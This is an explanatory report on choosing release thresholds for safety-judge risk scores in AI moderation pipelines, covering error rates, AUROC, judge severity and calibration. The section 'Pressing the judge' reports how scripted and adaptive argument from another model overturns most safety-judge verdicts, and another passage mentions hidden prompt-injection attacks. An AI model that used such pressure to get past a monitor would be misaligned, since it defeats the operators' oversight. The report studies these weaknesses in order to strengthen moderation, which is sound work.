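# Setting release thresholds on risk scores in generate-then-check AI pipelines

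## How a pipeline decides what to release

In a generate-then-check pipeline, one AI model, the generator, writes a draft, and another, the checker, assesses it before the user sees anything. Some checkers are small classifiers trained for this task. Others, called judges, are large language models that grade the draft against a written rubric. The checker gives each draft a risk score, and the pipeline compares the score with a fixed number called the release threshold. Drafts that score below the threshold go to the user, and the pipeline withholds the rest.

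Chatbot operators run such checks to catch sexual content, hate, violence and encouragement of self-harm that the generator's training has failed to prevent. Checkers pass some harmful drafts and block some harmless ones, so whoever sets the threshold decides how many of each to accept. A score with only a few levels, such as 1 to 5, makes this decision harder because it allows only a few possible thresholds.

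### The path of one draft

A user sends a prompt and the generator writes a draft. The pipeline holds the draft back while the checker reads it, which delays even harmless drafts. *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (Hu, Park and colleagues, 2026) notes that an operator who checks responses must either delay text that would otherwise appear word by word or retract text that the user has already begun to read. After reading the draft, the checker returns a score, s. Here a higher score always means more risk. The pipeline releases the draft to the user if s is at most the release threshold, t, and withholds it if s is higher.

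Pipelines differ in what they give the user when they withhold a draft. The filter in *Don't Walk the Line* (Ball and Haupt, 2025) returns a stock refusal. *MultiRisk* (Joshi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also allows the system to ask the generator for a new draft. The pipeline of Hu and colleagues can rewrite a flagged response once and send the rewrite through the same filter. If the filter flags the rewrite too, the pipeline blocks it permanently. An operator can also queue withheld drafts for human review, which makes sense when the user can wait.

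*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) describes a small example of a pipeline that released an answer only if its risk score was below 0.5. The checker, Jev, returns a probability in answer to a yes-or-no question written by the developer, in this case whether a text gives harmful, dangerous, illegal or unethical assistance. Prompts that looked neither clearly safe nor clearly dangerous went to a small open-weight generator, and Jev scored the answers. The pipeline released the answer to "What is suicide?", which scored 0.03, but withheld the answer to a harmless question about choking an opponent in judo, which scored 0.80. Of the 79 answers Jev scored, 13 were too high for release. One of the researchers read all 13 and judged seven harmful and six safe.

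The checker in such a pipeline scores the draft, and a dangerous prompt often yields a harmless draft. Hu and colleagues had annotators label 1,250 single-turn conversations, deliberately including many harmful requests. Only 37 of the 618 prompts labelled harmful led to a harmful response, because the generators (GPT-4 and GPT-5.1) mostly declined or answered safely. Another nine harmful responses came from harmless prompts. One of these prompts was a plain sentence about the thumbscrew as a historical instrument, and the response described in detail how the device breaks bones.

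### Binary, ordinal and continuous scores

The simplest checker gives a binary verdict, safe or unsafe, and leaves the operator no threshold to move. There is often a finer number underneath. Before a language model prints the word "safe" or "unsafe" it computes a value, called a logit, for each of the two words. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlexGuard*, turn the pair into a probability by the usual formula,

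p(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe)),

where the two z's are the logits, and they set a threshold on p.

An ordinal score ranks risk in levels but doesn't measure the distance between them. Level 4 is riskier than level 3, but the step between them may not be the same size as the step from 1 to 2. Ding and colleagues' benchmark uses five levels, from benign to extreme. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety, the filter in Hu and colleagues' study, grades text as safe, low, medium or high.

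A continuous score, such as Jev's probability, can take any value in a range, so its threshold can be finely adjusted. In practice, the line between continuous and ordinal scores is blurred. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, the documentation for its Gemini models, describes a severity score from 0.0 to 1.0, rounded to one decimal place, which the service divides into four levels (negligible, low, medium and high). Developers can block content rated low and above, medium and above, or high only, or they can switch automatic blocking off. Other scores are nominally continuous but rarely take intermediate values. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined a guard model that reasons before giving its verdict and found that 99.8% of its probabilities were at zero or one, so thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7 would treat nearly all of its traffic alike.

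### Two errors and an invented example

A pipeline can release a harmful draft or withhold a harmless one. The miss rate is the share of harmful drafts that the pipeline releases. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless drafts that it withholds. Many papers call this the false-positive rate, and they often report the true-positive rate, which is one minus the miss rate. Prevalence is the share of all drafts, before any checking, that are harmful.

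The worked numbers from here on come from an invented example. A chat service produces 100,000 drafts a day, of which 1,000 are harmful, so prevalence is 1%. A checker scores every draft from 1 to 5. The example assumes that the true label of each draft is known, though a real service would need human annotators to determine it. The last two columns of the table give the error rates if the operator sets t at the level in that row.

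| Level | Harmful drafts | Harmless drafts | Miss rate if t is this level | False-alarm rate if t is this level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 89,100 | 1% | 10% |
| 2 | 40 | 7,920 | 5% | 2% |
| 3 | 150 | 1,485 | 20% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 300 | 396 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 500 | 99 | 100% | 0% |
| All | 1,000 | 99,000 | | |

At t=2, the pipeline releases levels 1 and 2, which hold 10 + 40 = 50 of the 1,000 harmful drafts, a miss rate of 5%. It withholds levels 3, 4 and 5, which hold 1,485 + 396 + 99 = 1,980 of the 99,000 harmless drafts, a false-alarm rate of 2%. The same calculation gives the other rows.

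Each error rate has its own denominator, and neither is calculated using prevalence. But prevalence does affect how many drafts each rate represents. At t=2, the pipeline withholds 950 harmful drafts and 1,980 harmless ones. About two of every three withheld drafts are harmless, even though the false-alarm rate is only 2%, because harmless drafts are much more common than harmful ones.

One per cent is a convenient figure, and real prevalence depends heavily on where the drafts come from. In Hu and colleagues' benchmark, 46 of 1,250 responses (3.7%) were harmful. The researchers also replayed 150,454 inputs from two days of production traffic, with the filter on responses only. The filter blocked 0.11% of turns, and an automatic grader marked as harmful 0.08% of the responses that were shown. Even if every blocked response was harmful, prevalence was below 0.2% by the grader's labels. Privacy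 rules kept humans from checking those labels, so this figure is rough.

The choice of denominator can make a filter's errors look rare or common. On the benchmark, Azure's filter at its medium setting blocked 120 of the 1,250 responses and let through 30 of the 46 harmful ones, a miss rate of 65%. Hu and colleagues report "harmful exposure" of 2.4% because they divide the same 30 responses by all 1,250 turns. Their false-positive rate of 2.1% counts the 26 blocked turns in which the prompt was safe, again out of all turns. By the definition used here, the filter withheld 104 of 1,204 harmless responses, a false-alarm rate of 8.6%. Their measures suit a product team that wants to know how often customers have a bad experience, while the miss rate and false-alarm rate show how often the filter errs on harmful and harmless responses.

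### What moving the threshold does

A threshold's operating point is the pair of error rates it produces on given traffic. The invented checker has four useful operating points, at t=1, 2, 3 and 4, because t=5 releases every draft and a threshold below 1 withholds every draft. An operator who wants a miss rate of 10% cannot get it by choosing a threshold, since the miss rate jumps from 5% at t=2 to 20% at t=3. Setting t to 2.5 has the same effect as setting it to 2, because no draft scores between 2 and 3. The pipeline could reach about 10% by also releasing a random third of the drafts that score 3, but it would then treat drafts with identical scores differently.

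Real scales have the same gaps. Azure's four severity levels allow three cut-offs. On Hu and colleagues' benchmark, the filter blocked 1.8% of responses when it acted on high severity only, 9.6% when it acted on medium and above, and 41.0% when it acted on low and above. A team that found the medium cut-off slightly too lenient would have to move to the low one and accept more than four times as many blocks.

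Moving t by one step changes whether drafts at exactly one level are released. Going from t=2 to t=3 in the example releases all 1,635 drafts at level 3, of which 1,485 are harmless and 150 are harmful. Each step up adds misses and removes false alarms, and each step down does the reverse. Moving t doesn't change the scores, whereas a better checker would score the drafts differently. If it gave 50 of the harmful drafts now at level 3 a score of 4, and changed nothing else, the miss rate at t=3 would fall from 20% to 15% and the false-alarm rate would stay at 0.5%. No threshold on the old scores can achieve that combination. Choosing among the four settings requires some view of how serious each kind of error is.

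Medical testing has long involved the same trade-off. Broemeling (2011), in *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, discusses mammograms from 60 women, half of whom had breast cancer, which a radiologist scored from 1 (normal) to 5 (malignant). Counting only a 5 as positive catches 12 of the 30 cancers with no false alarms. Counting 4 and 5 catches 23 cancers but wrongly flags 8 of the 30 healthy women. Counting 3 as well catches 29 but wrongly flags 19. Cognetti and Krishnamachari found the same trade-off when they ran their pipeline with and without its check on answers, which amounts to comparing a threshold of 0.5 with one that releases everything. The check cut the number of harmful prompts that got an answer from 47 to 40 out of 720, but raised refusals of harmless prompts from 4 to 10 out of 250.

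Moving the threshold is different from redefining harm, although some studies do both at once. When Ding and colleagues compare strict, moderate and loose moderation, a low-severity response counts as unsafe only under the strict regime. Hu and colleagues also change their harm label with the filter setting when they test the low and high cut-offs. Error rates from such comparisons do not show the trade-off for one fixed set of harmful drafts. In the invented example, the same 1,000 drafts count as harmful at every value of t.

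An operating point also depends on the traffic, as well as the threshold. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta that labels content only as safe or unsafe. On a curated set, it missed 15% of violations and wrongly blocked 9% of harmless items. On AgentDojo, a test in which attackers hide instructions in the material that an AI agent reads, it wrongly blocked about the same share of harmless items, 10%, but missed 46% of the attacks. The generator also affects error rates. Ball and Haupt argue that training a generator to avoid its filter often pushes its drafts close to the threshold, where the filter makes more errors of both kinds.

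### Measuring a checker apart from its threshold

A miss rate alone is little use for comparing checkers, because any checker with a graded score can show a low miss rate at some threshold. One vendor might advertise a miss rate of 1% and another 5%, and both could be selling the invented checker, the first with t=1 and the second with t=2. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) points out that the default thresholds of two language-model judges are arbitrary points on different curves, so the judge with the higher reported sensitivity can be worse at every false-alarm rate. A fair comparison uses the whole curves, or miss rates at the same false-alarm rate.

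A common summary of the whole curve is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the true-positive rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful draft scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. Ordinal scores produce many ties, and a tie counts as half, a convention that Broemeling and *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026), a study of rating scales for language-model judges, both follow:

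AUROC = P(harmful scores higher) + ½ × P(equal scores).

An AUROC of 0.5 means that the checker ranks drafts no better than chance, and 1 means that every harmful draft scores above every harmless one. In the invented example, the harmful draft scores higher in 98.1% of pairs and ties in 1.6%, which gives an AUROC of about 0.989. For the mammograms, Broemeling estimates these proportions at 0.688 and 0.186, which gives about 0.78.

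AUROC depends only on how the checker ranks drafts, not on where the operator sets t. The invented checker has an AUROC of 0.989 both at t=1, where it misses 1% of harmful drafts, and at t=4, where it misses half. For this reason, *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports the false-positive and true-positive rates at a frozen threshold separately from AUROC. Because AUROC averages over the whole curve, it can also hide poor performance at low false-alarm rates, which services with mostly harmless traffic need. When false alarms were limited to 1%, the reasoning guard with the pinned scores kept only about a tenth of its recall, the share of harmful items it catches.

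### Scores that run the other way

Some systems score safety or quality instead of risk, so they accept high scores rather than low ones. In *SafeSpec* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a small model drafts a response piece by piece while a larger model gives each piece a safety score. If a piece scores below the threshold, the system treats it as unsafe, goes back a step and samples several new candidates. In *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (2026), a generator turns articles of European privacy law into formal rules, and four checkers grade each draft from 0 to 100 for quality. The generator revises the draft until the average passes 70, and only then does a human validate it. Raising the threshold makes both systems stricter, whereas raising t makes a pipeline with a risk score more lenient.

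Papers also use different conventions for a draft whose score equals the threshold. Joshi and colleagues release a draft when its score is at or below the threshold, as this report does. Ball and Haupt, like Ding and colleagues, withhold it when its score is at or above the threshold. The two rules hardly differ for a finely graded probability, because few drafts score exactly at the threshold, but on a five-level scale they differ by a whole level. In the invented example, a threshold of 3 gives a miss rate of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 0.5% under the first rule, and 5% and 2% under the second.

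## What an ordinal risk score measures and how it errs

A language-model judge's score begins with a policy, an operator's written description of forbidden content. The operator turns the policy into a rubric, which describes what belongs at each level. The pipeline sends the judge a prompt containing the rubric and the draft, and a short program extracts the level from the judge's reply. Mistakes can enter at every step, and they all affect the score that the pipeline compares with t.

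### From a policy to a level

*Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes such a judge in full. The judge's policy has twenty principles, including physical harm, privacy and child safety, each with five levels from safe (1) to critical risk (5). For physical harm, level 2 is a vague reference that someone could misread, level 3 a detailed description of a harmful act without instructions, level 4 step-by-step instructions for hurting someone, and level 5 detailed instructions for weapons or mass harm.

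One prompt contains all twenty principles with their level descriptions, the user's question and the text to score. The judge must reply in JSON, giving each principle a whole-number score from 1 to 5 and a short reason. A program checks that all twenty scores are present and rejects or retries a malformed reply.

Malformed replies can be common. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, allowed up to two retries and still got malformed replies from Gemini 3 Flash in 153 of 735 trials. A live pipeline needs a rule for these cases. Withholding the draft is cautious, but it adds false alarms unrelated to the judge's scores.

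Li and colleagues compared their two judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, with three people on 80 texts. On final answers, a judge and a person gave the same level 86.7% of the time, compared with 84.3% for two people. Many of these matches were probably pairs of 1s, because most principles don't apply to any given text. Agreeing on whether a score reaches 4, the researchers' threshold for unsafe content, is a harder test. Agreement on this, corrected for chance (Cohen's kappa), was 0.74 between a judge and a person and 0.68 between two people.

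### Three scales compared

*Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) used a ten-level scale to label 11,100 responses to harmful requests, most of them disguised to get past a model's safety training. Annotators scored how much the response would help someone do harm and ignored how harmful the request was. Levels 1 to 4 form a safe band, 5 and 6 a suspicious band, and 7 to 10 an unsafe band. Annotators were told to put borderline cases in the middle band, and when three reviewers chose three different bands, the final score was also 5 or 6. A 5 can therefore mean that a response gives some harmful help, or that reviewers disagreed about whether it does.

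The text filter in Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety scores hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm separately, each from 0 to 7. It can merge neighbouring levels and return only 0, 2, 4 or 6, which correspond to the safe, low, medium and high grades. By default, Microsoft filters prompts and responses at medium severity in all four categories, so the filter withholds text at level 4 and above. For image models, Microsoft sets a stricter default, at low severity.

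| Scale | Levels | What a higher level means | Where the line falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-level research rubric | 1–5 for each of 20 principles | A graver breach of the principle | 4 and above is unsafe |
| Ten-level research rubric | 1–10 | More practical help with doing harm | 5–6 is suspicious, 7 and above unsafe |
| Azure text filter | 0–7 for each of four categories, or four merged levels | Worse consequences of showing the text | The default withholds 4 and above |

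A score of 4 means high risk on the five-level rubric, relatively safe on the ten-level one and medium on Azure's. Direct instructions for hurting someone score 4 out of 5 on Li and colleagues' rubric. Azure's definitions put them at level 5 of 7, which is medium, so an operator who set the filter to act only on high severity would release them. A single level can also cover very different texts. Azure's low level for hate includes both prejudice and stereotypes and text that praises or defends an identity group. A cut-off at low would withhold all of it.

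The names of the settings can also mislead. In its table of filter settings, Microsoft labels "low" the least restrictive and "high" the most restrictive, but the behaviour described beside those labels is the reverse. The "low" setting flags everything from low severity upwards, while "high" flags only the most severe content. For its Windows programming interfaces, Microsoft says the default "medium" setting returns levels 0 to 3, but its entry for "high" lists level 3 as blocked.

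All three scales measure how bad a text is, not how likely it is to be harmful. Estimating that likelihood requires labelled data and a separate calculation.

### Why 4 is not twice 2

An ordinal scale only ranks its levels, so an operator could rename levels 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 1, 2, 3, 10 and 50, rename the threshold to match, and release the same drafts. Level 4 would then look five times as risky as level 2 instead of twice as risky, though the drafts had not changed. In the invented example, 0.5% of the drafts at level 2 and 43% of those at level 4 are harmful, a ratio of about 86.

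Averages depend on the numbers assigned to the levels because they treat every step as the same size. Suppose one text scores 5 on a single principle and 1 on the other nineteen, and another scores 2 on five principles and 1 on the other fifteen. The means are 1.20 and 1.25, so the text with five minor concerns looks worse than the one with a critical violation. Li and colleagues avoid this by using a text's highest score on any principle to decide whether it is unsafe. But they first average their two judges' scores on each principle, so a 5 and a 3 count as unsafe, while a 5 and a 2 do not. Treating a 5 and a 3 as equivalent to two 4s assumes that the step from 3 to 4 is the same size as the step from 4 to 5.

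Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, estimated the steps instead of assuming them. They had nine language models rate social-media comments on ten questions, from the comment's general sentiment to whether it called for genocide. Nine of the questions had five possible answers and one had three. They analysed the ratings with a Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing:

log(p_k / p_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k.

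Here p_k is the probability that a rater chooses level k, θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is how hard it is to score highly on the question, and α is how reluctant the rater is to give high scores. τ_k is the added difficulty of moving from level k−1 to level k.

The hurdle to each level is the point at which a comment is hateful enough to make that level more likely than the one below. On a scale that works, each hurdle is higher than the one before. If the hurdle to level 4 is lower than the hurdle to level 3, level 3 is never the most likely rating, because any comment hateful enough to make 3 more likely than 2 is already hateful enough to make 4 more likely than 3.

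Sachdeva and Boudol found the hurdles in the right order for questions such as sentiment and respect, and one step out of order for insult and status. The hurdles for dehumanisation, violence and genocide followed no general order. The models still agreed well with one another on the violence question (0.76 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement), so checking agreement alone would not have revealed the problem. When levels are disordered, a higher level no longer reliably marks a worse text. Merging the disordered levels with their neighbours fixes this but leaves the operator with fewer thresholds.

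### Finer scores from the same judge

A printed level, like a printed "safe" or "unsafe", has finer numbers underneath: the judge's probabilities for the possible next tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes. A pipeline can combine the probabilities of the level tokens into a probability-weighted mean:

score = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + 3 × p(3) + 4 × p(4) + 5 × p(5),

where p(k) is the probability of the token for level k, rescaled so that the five add up to 1. Suppose a judge prints 3 for two drafts. For one, the probabilities of levels 2, 3 and 4 are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and for the other they are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The weighted means are 3.2 and 2.8, so a threshold of 3 now separates the drafts.

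Like any average, the weighted mean assumes equal steps between levels. The combined probability of levels 4 and 5 does not, and it separates the same two drafts, with values of 0.3 and 0.1.

Both scores need an interface that returns the probability of every level at the point in the reply where the level appears. Many commercial interfaces no longer return token probabilities, as *Jagged Judges* (2026) notes, partly because outsiders can use them to extract information about the model. Reasoning models deliberate in writing before they give a level, and by then nearly all the probability may be on one answer, as it was for the reasoning guard whose scores were almost always zero or one. Some models also write 10 as two tokens, so on a ten-level scale the probability of "1" covers both level 1 and level 10.

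Repeated sampling needs only ordinary text replies and a temperature above zero, where temperature is the setting that controls how random a model's output is. The pipeline asks the judge several times and averages the levels, or calculates the share of replies at level 4 or above. Three replies on a five-level scale give 13 possible averages but take three times as much compute as one. Asking the judge to state its confidence takes less compute, but models tend to be badly overconfident.

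Scoring an item repeatedly makes the score steadier but not much more accurate. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 language models marked 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, and 11 of the models also marked 1,400 English essays. Each model marked each essay at least three times. On the Portuguese essays, nine of the 12 models reached the study's reliability target of 0.80 with a single reading, and the other three needed two.

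On three of the four sets of English essays, even the best judge was further from the human marks than two trained people were from each other. On the Portuguese essays, differences between repeated readings made up 7.8% of the variation in marks, consistent differences between judges made up 16.7%, and judges' disagreements over particular essays made up 14.3%. Averaging repeated readings from one judge reduces only the first of these three sources of variation.

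### Harsh and lenient judges

Examiners call the consistent differences between judges "severity". On the Portuguese exam's scale of 0 to 1,000, the most lenient judge, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above the human marks, and the harshest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 points below them. All 12 judges correlated about equally well with the human marks, between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation ignores any constant shift, so it does not measure this kind of error. On the English essays, two trained people's average marks differed by about 1% of the score range, while the gap between the harshest and most lenient judges was 15% to 33%. A range over 11 judges is naturally wider than a gap between two people, but the judges' spread was still 8 to 15 times as large when Sunkavalli compared standard deviations.

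A marker's severity matters a great deal when scores are compared with a fixed threshold. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of the essays in the set passed on the human marks but failed on those from Amazon's Nova Lite. A correction based on 100 human-marked essays cut this to 10%.

Sunkavalli also tested whether severity distorts comparisons between judges, by ranking the judges on their agreement with human marks, then removing each judge's severity and ranking them again. Sixteen pairs of judges swapped places, but none of the swaps was larger than chance could produce. The test could have detected only large reversals, so smaller ones remain possible. The result also covers only rankings, so it does not show that severity is harmless to a release threshold, which is a fixed line like the pass mark.

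Essay marks differ from risk scores, so the gaps may be a different size in safety work. Sachdeva and Boudol offer closer evidence. They placed their nine models on a scale built from human ratings, using 70 comments that each had more than 200 human annotations. All nine flagged hateful content more readily than the median human rater. (The paper uses "severity" to mean how hateful a comment must be before a rater flags it, so its low-severity models are the ones described here as harsh.) Across a larger group of 33 models, those with higher scores on a general capability index tended to flag less readily, with a correlation of 0.52. Replacing a judge with a more capable one may therefore let more content through at the same threshold.

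If a judge becomes harsher on every draft by the same amount, the error rates at a given threshold change but the ranking stays almost intact. Suppose a new judge scored every draft in the invented example one level higher, with 5 as the ceiling. At t=2, the miss rate would fall from 5% to 1% and the false-alarm rate would rise from 2% to 10%. Raising t to 3 would restore the old rates. The ranking would change only at the top, where the old 4s and 5s would all score 5 and no threshold could separate them.

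Harshness that varies with the subject causes both problems. In a larger set of 5,990 comments, Sachdeva and Boudol checked whether each model treated comments about each of 14 groups as its overall harshness would predict. In 82 of the 126 pairings of model and group, it did not. All nine models were quicker to flag comments aimed at Muslims, and most were slower to flag comments aimed at gay people. A model can therefore rank one of two equally hateful comments above the other, and a single threshold can produce different miss rates for attacks on different groups.

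### Bunching and halo

Some judges bunch their scores towards the middle of the scale. On the Portuguese essays, the judges scored the weakest fifth an average of 62 points above the human marks and the strongest fifth an average of 216 points below. Some of this is a statistical artefact of errors in the human marks. The essays with the lowest marks include some that deserved better, and almost any second marker will score those higher.

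The English essays allowed a fairer test because two people had marked each one. Sunkavalli grouped the essays by one person's marks and compared the judges' scores with the other person's marks. Bunching remained in two of the four sets, disappeared in one and reversed in the last, so an operator would have to check for bunching on their own rubric.

Bunching moves the operating point by different amounts at different thresholds. If half of the level 5 drafts in the invented example moved to level 4, the miss rate at t=4 would rise from 50% to 75%, but nothing would change at t=3. Bunching also makes the ranking worse on a short scale, because drafts that had different scores now tie.

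A halo effect occurs when a marker's overall impression influences scores that should be separate. This could affect a judge that scores twenty principles in one reply. Sunkavalli measured halo as the correlation that remained between a judge's sub-scores after accounting for essay quality. The planned comparison suggested that judges had more halo than trained people, but it compared judges on Portuguese essays with people on English ones. In a later check on the same English essays, no judge had more halo than the worse of the two human markers, and Sunkavalli treats the question as unresolved.

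Using a separate call for each sub-score cut the median halo from 0.31 to 0.16 and reduced it in five of the six judges tested. In a filter with a threshold for each category, halo might give an insulting but peaceful draft an extra point for violence, ranking it above more violent drafts and perhaps putting it over the violence threshold. Twenty separate calls would cost far more than one, so this remedy is better suited to a short list of categories.

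### New versions of the judge

A judge that an operator rents from a provider can change when the provider updates it. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and in all five the average mark shifted by more than chance would explain. On average, Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, and Nova 2 Lite marked 125 points higher than Nova Lite. The smallest shift, between two versions of Claude Opus, was 19 points.

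Sunkavalli had predicted that updates would change severity but not agreement with human marks. The prediction failed, because agreement, measured by weighted kappa, clearly changed in four of the five pairs. But weighted kappa falls when every mark moves away from the human average, and correlation with the human marks changed by no more than 0.03 in any pair. The updates therefore mainly shifted the operating point and left the ranking about as good as before.

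Marking the same 20 essays with both versions would have detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point shift would have taken about 100 essays. This comparison is possible only if the old version is still running or its scores are on file, and one of the 12 judges became unavailable partway through the study.

### Rewording the policy

A fixed judge can also change its verdict when someone rewords the policy. Weng and colleagues tested this by having judges label records of AI agents' actions as safe or unsafe under different wordings of the policy. Three annotators unanimously agreed that the rewordings kept the policy's meaning. Judges sometimes change their verdicts even when the prompt stays the same, so the researchers also repeated the original prompt and subtracted this baseline rate of change, which ranged from 0.7% to 6.8%.

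Moving the policy's exceptions into a section at the front changed 9.1% of DeepSeek V3.2's verdicts beyond the baseline, and between 6% and 7% of Claude Haiku 4.5's and Gemini 3 Flash's. Rearranging the syntax changed 10.4% of Gemini's. GPT-5.4 mini showed no significant effect over the whole set of equivalent rewordings.

Deliberately switching from a strict policy to a lenient one changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, almost all from unsafe to safe. That is several times as many as the cosmetic changes moved, so the figures support a milder conclusion than the one Weng and colleagues draw, that judges react to real and cosmetic changes with comparable strength. Still, the policy's wording acts as a second threshold. An operator can loosen a pipeline by editing the policy as well as by raising t, and may do so by accident.

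Equivalent rewordings mostly preserved the ranking of cases, with rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.94, but 2.9% to 7.4% of cases switched between pass and fail. Rewording can also shift the operating point when most of the changes go in the same direction. For example, putting the conditions for a safe verdict before those for an unsafe one pushed three of the four judges towards "safe".

Weng and colleagues rate a larger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, as fragile because 31% of its verdict changes came on clear-cut cases under equivalent rewordings. Those changes may be random variation, since the judge changed its verdict no more often after an equivalent rewording than after a repeat with the same wording.

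Question order can also matter. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed their ten questions, so that genocide came first and sentiment last, four of the nine models became significantly less likely to flag. Their odds of choosing the next level up fell by 24% to 46%. Reordering acts like a change in severity, so it mainly shifts the operating point.

### Pressing the judge

In *Jagged Judges*, researchers at Meta tested whether nine judge models would keep their verdicts under pressure. The 14 tasks covered safety, toxicity, detection of AI-written text and political answers. Half used a binary verdict and half a 1-to-5 scale. Trivial changes, such as repeating the prompt or adding random characters, altered 2% to 9% of verdicts, depending on the model. Ten rounds of scripted pushback altered 25% to 71%. When another language model wrote the arguments and adapted them to the judge's replies, 62%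 to 91% of verdicts changed.

The researchers chose hard cases, which raised some of these rates. On an ordinary sample from one safety dataset, the share of verdicts changed by scripted pushback was 5 to 13 percentage points lower. The adaptive persuader's success rate stayed at about 70%.

A five-level scale gave some protection at first. A false claim that three reviewers disagreed overturned 32% of binary verdicts and 22% of five-level ones after one round, and 44% and 40% after ten. The comparison favors the five-level scale, because the researchers counted a five-level verdict as changed only if the score moved by at least two levels. A draft whose score went from 3 to 4 would cross a threshold of 3 without counting as a change.

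Pressure shifts the operating point in a direction that depends on the scale. Binary verdicts moved more often towards "unsafe", while five-level scores drifted towards "safe", which would raise the miss rate. Pressure also damages the ranking. Where the correct answer was known, 56% to 63% of the changes under scripted pressure moved away from it, as did 70% under adaptive pressure. A binary judge that was initially right 60% of the time and then flipped verdicts at random would get 60% of its changes wrong, so the scripted figures suggest that the pressure carried little useful information.

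For a judge that scores each draft once and receives no replies, the 2% to 9% range from trivial changes is a better guide to stability than the higher figures from pushback. The higher figures matter for a service that lets users, or software acting for them, argue against a decision to withhold.

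## Turning score levels into probabilities of harm

To weigh the harm of releasing a draft against the drawbacks of withholding it, an operator needs to know how often drafts with that score are harmful. Calibration estimates this frequency from a set of drafts that people have labelled, called the calibration set. Some calibration methods instead predict the rating a human would give, so an operator setting a threshold needs to know which of the two a method estimates.

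### Counting harmful drafts at each level

The simplest method is to count the harmful drafts at each level and divide by all the drafts there. In the invented example, where every true label is known, this gives:

| Level | Harmful drafts | All drafts | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 89,110 | 0.01% |
| 2 | 40 | 7,960 | 0.5% |
| 3 | 150 | 1,635 | 9.2% |
| 4 | 300 | 696 | 43% |
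| 5 | 500 | 599 | 83% |

These probabilities hold only while 1% of all drafts are harmful, and would need correcting for a service with a different prevalence.

In practice, an operator has labels for only a sample of drafts. A random sample of 1,000 drafts from this service would include about 891 at level 1, 80 at level 2, 16 at level 3, 7 at level 4 and 6 at level 5. If three of the seven drafts at level 4 were harmful, the estimated probability of harm at that level would be 43%, but the 95% confidence interval (by Wilson's formula, a standard choice for small samples) would run from 16% to 75%.

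Labelling the same number of drafts at each level makes better use of the annotators' time. If 43 of 100 drafts at level 4 are harmful, the interval narrows to 34–53%. High-scoring drafts are far more common in this sample than in the traffic, so the operator must weight each level by its share of traffic before calculating a miss rate or any other figure for the whole service.

The rate of harm at level 1 is harder to estimate. A sample of 100 labelled drafts from that level would almost certainly contain no harmful ones. When a sample contains none, the upper limit on the true rate is roughly three divided by the number of labels, which here is 3%. If 3% of level 1 drafts were harmful, there would be nearly 2,700 harmful drafts a day at that level, more than the service produces at all levels together. Lowering the upper limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 labels.

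A count of zero harmful drafts also gives an estimated probability of exactly zero, which implies more certainty than the data support. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to both the harmful and harmless counts at each level. With no harmful drafts among the 891 at level 1, this gives an estimate of about 0.06%, five times the true figure.

### Levels in the wrong order

Small samples can also put the levels in the wrong order. Suppose that, by chance, five of the seven drafts at level 4 were harmful and four of the six at level 5. The estimates would be 71% and 67%, so the higher level would look safer.

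Isotonic regression rules this out by assuming that the probability of harm never falls as the score rises. Among all the functions f that satisfy this condition, it chooses the one that minimises

Σ (f(s_i) − y_i)²,

where s_i is the score of draft i, and y_i is 1 if the draft is harmful and 0 if not. An algorithm called pool adjacent violators finds the answer. It works up the levels, and when the harmful share at one level is lower than at the level below, it pools the two and gives both their joint share. It then compares the pooled group with the next level down and pools again if necessary. Here it would pool levels 4 and 5, where nine of 13 drafts are harmful, and give both a probability of 69%. Pooling preserves the average over the calibration set exactly, as Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, note, so the estimates still imply nine harmful drafts.

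Any rule based on these probabilities would treat levels 4 and 5 alike, although the true figures are 43% and 83%. More labels would separate them again. But if the levels are out of order because of the rubric, as on some of Sachdeva and Boudol's questions, more labels won't correct the order, and the operator should leave the levels merged.

Isotonic regression makes no other assumption about the shape of the relationship. This flexibility makes it more likely to overfit a small calibration set, as *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) notes. On a five-level score it estimates at most five numbers, which limits overfitting, but it could still assign a 100% probability of harm to a level with only three labelled drafts if all three were harmful.

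### Fitting a curve through the levels

Platt scaling fits a smooth curve with only two parameters, A and B:

p(harm) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(A × s + B))).

All the labels help to estimate both parameters, so labels from other levels improve the estimate for a level that has few. But the curve assumes that the log-odds of harm, the logarithm of the ratio of harmful to harmless drafts, rise by the same amount from each level to the next. In the invented example, they rise by 3.8, 3.0, 2.0 and 1.9. Fitted to all 100,000 drafts, the curve gives probabilities of 0.04%, 0.5%, 5.8%, 42% and 89% for levels 1 to 5. The estimate for level 3 is well below the true 9.2%, and more labels would not correct it.

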